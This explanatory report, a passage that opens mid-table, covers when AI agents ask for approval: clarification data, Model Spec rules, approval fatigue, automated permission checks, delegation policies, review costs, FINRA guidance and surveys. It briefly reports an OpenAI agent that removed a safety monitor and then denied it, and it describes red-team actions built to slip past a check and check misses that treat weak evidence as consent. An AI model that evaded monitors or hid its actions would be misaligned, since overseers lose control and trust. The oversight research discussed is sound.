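| To get approval before acting | 11% | They had changed their requirements | 5% |

*The five most common reasons on each side in Anthropic's February 2026 study.*

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval. In most of the others, the agent needed a choice or a fact from the user, so removing permission prompts would not prevent them. Missing credentials account for 12% of stops, and an owner can prevent some of these by providing access when handing over a standing task. Otherwise, an agent that can't open a database at 2 a.m. will probably get nothing done until morning.

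People most often interrupted Claude to supply context or a correction. Claude evidently doesn't always recognise what it is missing, or doesn't ask for it early enough.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted Claude more often as tasks became harder, but the rise was slower, and Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty.

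That may be right, but harder tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked questions at random moments might produce some of the same pattern. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. A more direct test would be to count how often the user's answer changed what the agent was about to do. If users nearly always picked the option the agent would have chosen anyway, most of the questions wasted time.

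Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers had built on its models. People had some involvement in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds, and complex jobs may come from more experienced users, who supervise less closely. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. It classified 0.8% of all the calls as irreversible, or about 8,000 actions in this sample.

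### What developers tell models about asking

Anthropic trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and encourages other developers to do the same with their models. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces the company's general guidance for Claude, which explains what behaviour Anthropic wants and why. Anthropic uses this guidance in training, but warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to it.

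OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can change them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that nothing in a conversation can override a rule at the top level, called Root. Only OpenAI can set the rules at the next level, and developers can change those at the level below. A user can set aside a User-level rule by clearly saying so, and the lowest rules stop applying when the context makes it obvious that they should.

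Under a User-level rule on side effects, OpenAI's models need explicit and specific permission before they burden the user with more than the request naturally implies, or affect other people in ways that go beyond social norms. If an investor tells a portfolio agent to raise cash to 10% of the account, selling some shares is part of the request. But if the only quick way to do it creates a large tax bill, the agent should ask first.

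This rule was at Root level until October. Users can now waive it, although a vague "do whatever it takes" probably shouldn't count as a waiver, since the rule requires specific permission.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another reason to ask: the user might not endorse the request after thinking about it. In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked for help resisting impulsive orders of sweets now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or would rather wait, because ordering immediately would ignore the earlier request and refusing would take that request too far.

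An agent must not treat its prediction of what someone would decide as a decision they have already made. This matters in ongoing work, where an agent builds up a long record of its owner's choices. An owner who has approved 20 similar sales will probably approve the next one, but the agent does not have approval for that sale until the owner gives it.

The revised Spec also adds a Root-level rule on human control. The model must obey a legitimate instruction to pause or stop even when it is confident that it is right, though it can object through proper channels. It may not hide information, evade monitoring or use delegation to avoid a restriction. For example, an agent that lacks permission to delete a file should not have a second agent delete it.

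Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves difficult cases unclear. The cake example illustrates this well, since asking takes a few seconds and the user is plainly there to answer. The Spec's examples would be more useful for long-running agents if one of them showed an agent deciding overnight whether a question is worth several hours' delay.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, Newsroom America reports. A week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

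### From approving to watching

As people get used to an agent, they let it act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, which lets every action go ahead without a permission prompt, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

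Anthropic thinks people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. New users rarely need to interrupt an action because they check it before it happens. Anthropic therefore advises regulators not to require approval of every action, because it expects that requirement to slow people down without necessarily making them safer.

The two trends fit that reading, but they don't measure how closely anyone was watching. A user on auto-approve can't reject a permission prompt and can only stop the agent by interrupting it, so some of the additional interruptions may be replacing rejections. Many interruptions are also unrelated to safety, since people stop Claude because it is slow or because they already have what they need. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

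The curve may also partly reflect which users kept using Claude Code. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was using it several times a day. These heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from the start.

In August 2026 Anthropic published figures that make the earlier approvals of permission prompts look less valuable. Users approved 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in an earlier account, but rejected 39% of the work plans Claude presented.

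A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of proposed actions if 97% of them were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous either, because people often send a plan back just to adjust it. Still, the large difference in approval rates between plans and permission prompts makes sense. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, before the agent has done much work. Permission prompts may arrive dozens of times a day, and many contain a line of code that takes some effort to understand.

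These figures support part of Anthropic's reading. Users who stop approving individual commands may be giving up very little real supervision, and they clearly exercise judgement when asked about the direction of the work. But reviewing plans can't entirely replace reviewing actions. In Anthropic's billing incident, a plan to "set up read-only access" would have looked fine, but Claude then chose the wrong role.

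The 97% covers only the prompts that people still saw, and many users had already found ways to avoid them. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered everything in a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets an agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off completely.

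### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also tested how well people read permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose.

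The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated permission check, a second model that decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Automated check allowed | 110 | 6 |

*Dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, calculated from its published totals.*

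The bottom row suggests that adding a tired person to the check would help very little. People caught six of the 116 commands that the check allowed. Together, the check and the people would have blocked 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all of them are harmless. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the people who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, which would exaggerate the decline.

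Fatigue changes when an agent should ask. The refund example for the rule in *Act or Escalate?* assumed that the person always decides correctly. If q is the chance that the person catches a mistake, asking is worthwhile when

(1 - p) × q × cost of a mistake > cost of a person's time

where p is again the chance that the agent is right. With the same $40 mistake and $4 of staff time, the threshold for asking rises from a 10% chance of being wrong to 20% if the reviewer catches only half of the mistakes. At the testers' 13.6% it is 74%, and at 5% asking is never worth the money. A reflexive click costs much less than $4, of course, but it also prevents very little.

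The testers' situation differed from ordinary work in ways that could have affected the result. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that the environment was safe. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care, and these commands were meant to look dangerous. The gap between the testers and the check is also so large that even if people caught five times as many of the commands in their own projects, they would catch 68%, still fewer than the check.

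More seriously, the experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless ones, which Anthropic measured separately.

Anthropic was testing its own product and has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping, although an outside company ran the sessions and recorded the testers' answers. Among customers on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, users who adopted the check produced about 25% more pull requests. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that the check is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

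### How an automated permission check works

Anthropic calls its check auto mode, and most actions never reach it. Reading files and searching text can't change anything, so they go ahead immediately. The agent can also edit files inside the project without being checked, because the user can review and undo those edits. The check examines riskier actions, such as running commands, contacting websites, starting other agents or changing files elsewhere on the computer. Auto mode also ignores permission rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run.

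The examination has two stages. First, a model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the same information before deciding.

| | Fast first stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 from real use | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

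*Anthropic's results for an earlier version of the check, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.*

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first had stopped. Out of 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would wrongly block about 17, and the two stages together about one. The 17% miss rate is the figure most relevant to overreach, but it is based on only about nine missed cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

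The check uses the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. An agent therefore can't influence the check with a claim such as "the user already agreed to this". The disadvantage is that the check has less information about the situation. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the check can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented.

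The check for whether a user authorised an action starts with what the user said. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised. A user who asks "Can we fix this?" hasn't authorised a repair. "Cancel my job" doesn't permit the agent to delete the job with the most similar name, which might belong to a colleague.

Most of the misses Anthropic examined came from this step. The check detected the danger but treated weak evidence as consent. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In other cases it relied on the user's earlier approval of something similar. Anthropic tried changing the check's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good. It has since given the check more information, such as whether a destination for code is public or private and whether a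 command would discard unsaved work.

Blocking an action doesn't normally stop the agent. The check sends back the reason for the block and an instruction to find a safer method rather than work around it. The agent may then continue another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. For a few actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, approval isn't enough, and users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

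The limit of 20 could interrupt standing tasks. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach it after about 5,000 harmless actions, which is a lot for one afternoon but not for a session open for weeks. If the agent runs without a user interface, as many scheduled agents do, there is nobody to ask, so Claude Code ends the process. The owner would need a separate alert to learn that the monitoring had stopped.

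Outside tests suggest that the newer version of the check misses fewer dangerous actions. Apollo Research, a UK company that tests AI safety, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of Apollo's examples to improve the check, and Apollo then tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these actions to get past the check, so the rate is a poor guide to how many of an agent's ordinary mistakes the check would miss.

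### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It analysed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, using only accounts whose owners allow it to analyse their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

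When people approved the actions themselves, 6.3% of sessions contained harm at or above that level that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The difference held at every level of severity.

These sessions have an advantage over the experiment, because people were doing their own work and had something to lose. But flagged sessions are not a random sample, and the percentage of them that contained serious harm depends on how readily the safety system flags each kind of session. If it flagged auto-mode sessions 2.6 times as often for unrelated reasons, serious harm could be equally common in both groups and still produce the same figures.

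Users also chose whether to turn on auto mode at the time, and those who did may have been more skilled, or may have avoided it for delicate work. There could also be a bias in the other direction, because auto mode allows longer sessions, which leave more time for something to go wrong.

A fairer comparison would randomly assign some users to manual approval and others to auto mode, then count serious harm across all their sessions. Anthropic has enough users to run one. Until it does, the flagged sessions modestly support the experiment's findings, and they are no evidence that people review better in their own projects.

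None of this applies to people who carefully examine every action, and Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for them.

### Cursor's check and the new defaults

Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar check called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it examines. After most blocks, the agent tries something safer, and only about 7% of chats include an interruption for the user. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked.

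Cursor's check can open files before it decides, which Anthropic's doesn't do. This can help when a command runs a script, because whether the command is harmless or destructive depends on what the script contains. Cursor uses a small model to keep the delay short, but it found that models that reasoned less were not always faster, because they sometimes took longer to interpret the policy.

To test the check, Cursor labelled 6,122 actions from its own developers' sessions and added artificial cases of serious harm, because normal work produces too few real ones. It also ran cases repeatedly to see whether the check's answer changed. If the check allowed the same action six times and blocked it four times, the policy was usually unclear.

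Gomes and McPeak give neither a miss rate nor a false alarm rate, so the 4% could be mostly good decisions or mostly bad ones. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, which counts only harmless actions. The 7% is good evidence that the check rarely interrupts people, but not that it is safe.

Both companies now run these checks by default. Cursor turns on Auto-review for new users. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to ask before every file change and command. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. In late October Anthropic began extending this to most of its Claude apps. It promised to email Enterprise customers' administrators before changing their default, and administrators can set a different mode or turn auto mode off.

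The February figures on experience may not apply to new users. Earlier users had to approve each action until they opted out, and may have learned from those prompts what a normal command looks like. New users see far fewer prompts, and there are no figures yet on whether they interrupt as often as earlier users did.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when changes to live systems could do serious damage. Fewer prompts should make that easier, but the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before fatigue had much time to build up. Reviewers of high-stakes changes therefore need more than another approval prompt, and could start by comparing the exact command with the original request.

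## Deciding what an agent may do without sign-off

People fail to catch most dangerous actions at permission prompts, so an organisation has to set many of an agent's limits before the agent starts work. Those limits are often spread across the agent's prompt, its list of tools and account settings, and they may contradict one another.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose putting the limits on an agent in a single document called an agentic delegation policy. The policy states the agent's purpose and authority, what it may remember, when it must hand over to a person, how people will monitor it, and what has to happen when its model or tools change.

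### Three levels of authority

The policy's three levels match the parts of a delegated boundary. The agent may take autonomous actions alone, may only propose advisory actions, and may never take prohibited actions, even if instructed to.

| | Hospital discharge agent | Code review agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Read the patient's chart, compare medication lists, look up appointments | Read the changed lines, run automated checks, look up the style guide |
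| Advisory | Flag medication conflicts and draft discharge instructions for a clinician | Draft comments for the programmer |
| Prohibited | Sign the discharge, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders | Merge pull requests, change protected branches, alter build and release settings |
| Stops when | Chart data stays missing for two hours, a system is down or a clinician steps in | The pull request closes or merges, or the programmer dismisses every suggestion |
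| After a model upgrade | Tests of every authority level and escalation rule, then clinical sign-off | New tests of accuracy and limits on a 30-day sample |

*Arora and colleagues' two worked examples, shortened.*

The safety of an advisory action depends on the judgment of the person who approves it, but an agent may not take a prohibited action even with approval. For example, a shop that lets its support agent pay small refunds might prohibit it from changing the bank account that receives the money. The shop should also withhold the tool that makes such changes, because limits enforced in software held better in the trading fleets than limits written in a prompt.

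Stop conditions force the agent to give up control, for instance after a maximum number of attempts, at a deadline or at a set level of uncertainty. Arora and colleagues point out that letting an agent keep trying is a decision, and that runaway behaviour often starts because nobody made that decision deliberately. A standing task also needs someone to take over the case when the agent stops. For example, a portfolio agent that fails three times to get a current price should stop trading and alert its owner rather than use yesterday's price.

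The rule on model upgrades covers more than accuracy, because a new model can give better answers and still ask for help at different times. *Act or Escalate?* measured how accurate eight models had to be before they acted alone more often than they escalated. The threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and about 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. A company that moved from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would therefore get an agent that acted alone at a much lower level of accuracy, even if the policy stayed the same.

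*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with the step at which proposed work takes effect outside the agent, such as a merge or a message to a customer, and naming the person responsible for that decision. The policy should then list what the reviewer must establish, with a test for each item where one exists. It should also give percentages as numbers of cases, because a small percentage can still mean a lot of work. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day and escalates 2% of them sends people 200 cases a day.

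### Whether the job needs an agent

Before writing a policy, a team should ask whether a simpler tool would do. Arora and colleagues suggest an agent when a task meets most of six criteria:

- nobody can reliably predict the number or order of the steps
- the information is unstructured or ambiguous
- the work involves acting across several systems
- people can check progress along the way
- the team can limit the possible harm
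- the agent should beat the existing method by a margin the team has set in advance

The hospital agent meets all six. Its target is to cut discharge delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes.

The code review agent fails four of the criteria for using an agent. It applies style rules to changed code, so its steps are largely predictable, the rules are explicit and it only needs to read one repository. Arora and colleagues also expect little gain in speed over the existing tools. Progress is easy to check and a programmer sees each comment before it appears, but those two points don't justify an agent. Arora and colleagues instead recommend a prompted model that receives the changed lines and returns comments, but has no authority to act.

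This argument applies to style checks but not to code review in general. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents spent three quarters of their turns reading and searching the repository, and fewer than a quarter of the bugs in private company code were visible in the changed lines. A tool given only those lines would miss much of the evidence. Finding bugs therefore probably meets the first two criteria, and approving merges also involves acting on another system.

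The test also has a more general weakness. Arora and colleagues would rule out an agent whose actions are irreversible or high-stakes, yet they accept one that helps discharge hospital patients because a clinician must sign the final order. The result therefore depends on how carefully the clinician reads that order. The researchers developed the criteria with two senior practitioners and have not tried them in a working organisation. The last criterion may be the most useful, since a team that sets its target beforehand can't later call any small improvement a success.

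### The delegation envelope

A list of permitted actions can be too coarse. For example, permission to "send email" covers both a delivery update and a promise to pay compensation. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls the set of actions an agent may take alone a delegation envelope, and defines it by the circumstances of each action. To act alone, the agent must be doing the task the person meant, on acceptable evidence, by a permitted method and with the organisation's authority.

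Because an agent can rarely be certain of all four, the rule uses a probability:

act alone only if P(authorised) ≥ α(R)

P(authorised) is the estimated probability that the action meets all four conditions. R is the action's severity, and α(R) is a threshold that rises with severity.

In Armesto and Kolb's example, an agent has to rebook a business trip because a meeting has moved. It must use the current travel policy and fares less than 15 minutes old. It may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the new fare costs at most $200 more. Even then, it only places a hold on the fare and drafts a message to the traveller. It needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international trip.

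If the four conditions are independent and the agent is 97% sure of each, it is only about 89% sure that all four are met. That might be enough for a fare hold, which it can release, but not for a purchase.

A series of permitted actions can add up to something the organisation would forbid. A company may let an employee draft and approve payments, but not approve a payment they drafted. A $50 limit on each refund doesn't stop an agent from refunding the same customer six times. A policy for long-running agents therefore needs limits per customer and per day as well as per action.

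The hardest part of using the formula is finding a believable probability. A model's own estimate will often be too high. *Act or Escalate?* compared models' implied confidence with their accuracy in 304 combinations of model and type of case, and found overconfidence in 66% of them. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its real accuracy of 78%, but for particular types of case they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

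An organisation can avoid some of this by using fixed rules wherever the facts allow. A program can check whether a flight is domestic and costs less than $200 extra without relying on a model's confidence estimate. Armesto and Kolb, executives at a software company, present the envelope as a framework for future tests and report no results from using it. They also give no values for α, so each organisation has to decide how much certainty to require.

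### When sign-off is worth its cost

The rule for escalating a single ticket can also help decide whether a whole class of actions should need sign-off. Review pays when

error rate × loss per error × reviewer's catch rate > cost of a review

The table gives an example with a 2% error rate and reviews that cost $3 each. Its last column uses the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

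| Loss per error | Saved by a perfect reviewer | Saved by one who catches half | Saved by one who catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $2.00 | $1.00 | $0.27 |
| $1,000 | $20.00 | $10.00 | $2.72 |
| $5,000 | $100.00 | $50.00 | $13.60 |

*Average saving per review, before subtracting the $3 cost.*

If an error would lose the company $1,000, a $3 review saves an average of $20 with a perfect reviewer but only $2.72 with the weakest, which is 28 cents less than the review costs. At $5,000, even the weakest reviewer is worth paying, but they miss most of the errors, so the company would still lose an average of $86.40 per action. A review can therefore be worth its cost even when the action remains far too dangerous to allow.

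Improving reviews may be a better investment than adding more of them. If a $9 review catches 80% of errors, it saves $16 on the $1,000 action, or $7 after its cost. To improve reviews, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises having the reviewer reach a judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation.

Approval fatigue lowers the share of errors a reviewer catches as the agent escalates more actions, so *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) recommends adjusting the threshold for asking to the reviewer's workload. Suppose 1,000 actions contain 20 errors, and a program flags 100 actions as risky, which contain 12 of those errors. A tired reviewer who reads all 1,000 actions and catches 13.6% of the errors finds about three. A reviewer who reads only the 100 flagged actions and catches half of the errors in them finds six.

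Errors that feed into later work are a reason to review more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the average cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 - a) + ha(1 + βa)

where a is the share of actions the agent takes without review, c is the cost of a review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β sets how strongly unreviewed errors spread. When h is less than c, the cheapest share is

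a = (c - h) / (2βh)

up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review if the expected harm is 30% of the review cost, but only 8% if it is 80%. Once the harm exceeds the review cost, people should review everything. The formula assumes that reviewers catch every error and that nobody can tell risky actions from safe ones, so the exact shares are not very useful. But the steep drop shows how much a decision about autonomy can depend on a rough guess about harm.

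### Irreversible harm and unknown error rates

The average loss is a poor guide when one mistake could ruin the organisation. Suppose an action has a one in ten million chance of causing a $20 million loss. The average loss is $2, less than the $3 cost of a review, so under the formula, the action needs no review. But an agent that takes this action a million times a year has nearly a 10% chance of causing the loss, which a company with $15 million couldn't cover. Reviewing every action would cost $3 million a year, and removing the agent's ability to cause the loss would probably cost much less.

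Many policies treat irreversibility as a separate reason to escalate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) tells an agent to escalate if its confidence is too low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds its budget. Any one of these is enough, so the agent must escalate an irreversible action even when its confidence is high.

Taken literally, this rule would require a person to approve every email a support agent sends, and the reviewer would soon stop reading them. It makes more sense to apply the rule only to actions that are both irreversible and serious. A short delay can also make an action reversible. For instance, a shop that pays its refunds at the end of the day has several hours to cancel a mistaken one. Tomašev and colleagues add that tasks whose outcomes are hard to verify need either a more trusted agent or more expensive oversight.

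An organisation may also not know the error rate. As a rough rule, if an agent completes n actions without an error, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. In the $1,000 example, a $3 review that catches every error stops being worth the cost when the error rate drops below 0.3%, so the agent would need to complete about 1,000 actions without an error before the shop could safely drop the review. For a $1 million loss, it would need a million. A track record can justify more freedom for small refunds, but rarely for actions that could do enormous damage. After a model upgrade, much of the old record may no longer apply.

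Telling the agent the penalty for a mistake helps only some models. *Act or Escalate?* gave models a penalty for wrong answers four times as large as the one for escalating. A small Qwen model's share of correct decisions about whether to escalate rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%, or to 78.8% when it also reasoned at length. Training on worked penalty calculations raised the share to nearly 100%, but those tests gave the model the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, the share fell to about 84% because the model made one up. An organisation would have to supply the figure from its own records.

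Some decisions may be too important to delegate. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies building the most advanced AI list the go/no-go decisions they reserve for people, such as whether to start a large training run, deploy a model internally or shut down an agent. It also suggests testing whether people really make these decisions by planting flawed proposals and counting how many they override. A bank could test its approvals of large payments the same way.

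### What FINRA suggests and what it requires

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, has addressed agents' authority more directly over the past year. Its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025 discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

*GenAI*, the relevant part of FINRA's report, warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and that their many steps can be hard to trace. It says firms "may wish to consider" how to monitor an agent's access, record its actions and restrict it, and where to involve a person. It doesn't say which actions need sign-off.

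The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the suggestions in FINRA's report create no new legal obligations. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), interprets the report as a sign that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or modified quality checks.

FINRA's Rule 3110 is binding, though it predates the suggestions about agents and doesn't mention them. It requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business, and FINRA's rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. A firm may therefore ignore a suggestion about agents, but it can't excuse poor supervision by saying that an agent made the trade.

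A later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, by Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, describes six types of agent that brokerage firms were beginning to explore, including some that watch for market manipulation and others that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. The post records what firms do and states that it creates no new requirements.

FINRA's report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that FINRA's suggested practices include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

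Under the last suggestion, an agent could prepare an order, but a person or a separate program would have to send it. UBS's agents seem to go further, since they carry out a trade themselves once an adviser approves it. The suggestion is sensible for a firm that has just begun using agents, because a wrong draft does far less harm than a wrong trade. It may be stricter than necessary for a firm with hard limits on its orders and a long record of testing them. Either kind of firm must still meet Rule 3110.

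### What people want to delegate

Regulators and companies decide what an agent may do, but the people it serves may want something different. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would hand to an AI that could do them completely. Each person rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it).

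| Area | Average score | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |

*Three of the nine areas in Wheeler and colleagues' survey.*

About as many people wanted an agent to do everything with their money as wanted it to do nothing, so a brokerage that picks one default for all its customers will give many of them the wrong one. Answers about work tasks averaged 1.96, and only 11.1% chose full automation.

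People in the survey who trusted an agent more wanted it to do more. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting about 0.47 more points of automation, after adjusting for other differences. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the analysis accounted for trust and other factors. The survey can't show that trust caused the preference, and unearned trust is a poor reason to give an agent authority.

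Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people favour bounded autonomy, in which an agent does much of the work but a person keeps some control. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Yet only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override the agent's work, while 66.2% asked for help or collaboration, which could range from advice to shared control. The question was how the AI should do the task and didn't mention approval, so some people may have taken their final say for granted.

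The respondents also knew more about AI than most people do, or believed they did, since 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable. The tasks were hypothetical, so someone who said they would let an agent manage their savings might feel differently after it made a bad trade.

Letting users write their own rules may not protect them either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants reviewed every action themselves, some had a model decide the routine cases, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that, across 113 participants, the standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative.

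Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person explicitly approved them. The model had correctly sent all seven to the participants in its group, who made the final decision there too. Rules are unlikely to help much if they still send actions to people who approve them in a hurry. This is a good reason to prohibit some actions outright, though a company with time to test its rules might write better ones than people in an experiment.

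### How companies set and revise limits

Few companies have clear limits on what agents may do alone, according to most surveys. Deloitte found that about 80% of organisations lacked mature controls for agents, such as a clear division between the decisions agents can make and those that need approval. The survey covered 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, according to GRC Report's *Deloitte Survey Finds Enterprises Charging Ahead With AI Agents*. In a Harvard Business Review survey covered by Fortune (2025), only 6% of companies fully trusted agents with core processes, and 39% were focusing on building guardrails and governance. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that few financial firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI.

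Companies that do require approval disagree about how much. Zapier, which sells automation software, asked executives how their companies oversee work done by AI.

| How people oversee the work | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| They step in only for high-stakes actions | 30% |
| They approve most actions | 29% |
| They approve every action they feasibly can | 26% |
| They approve nothing | 15% |

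*From Zapier's survey of executives.*

*Bounded Autonomy*, by the software marketplace G2, suggests a lighter approach. It reports that 54% of organisations mainly review unusual cases, while sensitive work requires human approval in 77% of cases. The two surveys' results don't match neatly, probably because the surveys used different questions and respondents. Executives may also describe the official policy rather than what staff do. Neither survey measured how carefully people review, so a company that requires approval for every action could have weaker oversight than one that requires it for only a few.

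*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) uses interviews to describe where companies place their limits. One organisation let agents work autonomously on understanding and modernising old software but left important design decisions to people. At another, AI wrote and reviewed most code while people kept control of the overall design. An automotive company gave AI little authority over the design of a whole system and more over improvements to a single module. Authority in these companies depended on the task, so a company may have no single level of autonomy for its agents.

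The 18 software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed, and the 115 they surveyed, set similar limits. They were fairly comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access and were strictest about sensitive data, administrator privileges, destructive actions and anything outside the task. How closely they checked an agent's work depended partly on how much they trusted it and on time pressure. Time pressure is a bad reason to check less, because it doesn't make the agent's actions any less dangerous.

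Surveys cover how companies change their limits later in much less detail. G2 reports that organisations build trust through pilots and tests, and Deloitte reports that successful ones start with low-risk work. Neither says how many clean results a company needs before it widens a limit. The best accounts come from individual companies, such as Meta, which requires a 60-day record before it relaxes the merge rules for a type of change.

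A company could base its decisions on two measures that Armesto and Kolb define. The false-autonomy rate is the share of unauthorised actions that the agent carries out without escalating. A high rate is a reason to tighten the limits. The over-escalation rate is the share of cases that the agent sends to a person even though the policy allows it to act. If that rate is high, the agent probably needs clearer rules or more testing before more authority.

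A long run of approvals is weaker evidence of what a person wants. Salerno and colleagues warn that people may keep approving because they are tired, so software shouldn't treat the habit as a lasting preference. They also want people to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action. If an owner refuses a sale because it relies on an old strategy, the agent should not propose the next sale on the same grounds.

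Companies also forget to revoke agents' authority. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by a security company, found that organisations increasingly base limits on an action's risk and on human authorisation, but that many are poor at retiring agents they no longer need. An agent that cleared a backlog of refunds may keep its payment credentials for months afterwards. An expiry date on those credentials would end its access even if nobody remembered to revoke it.
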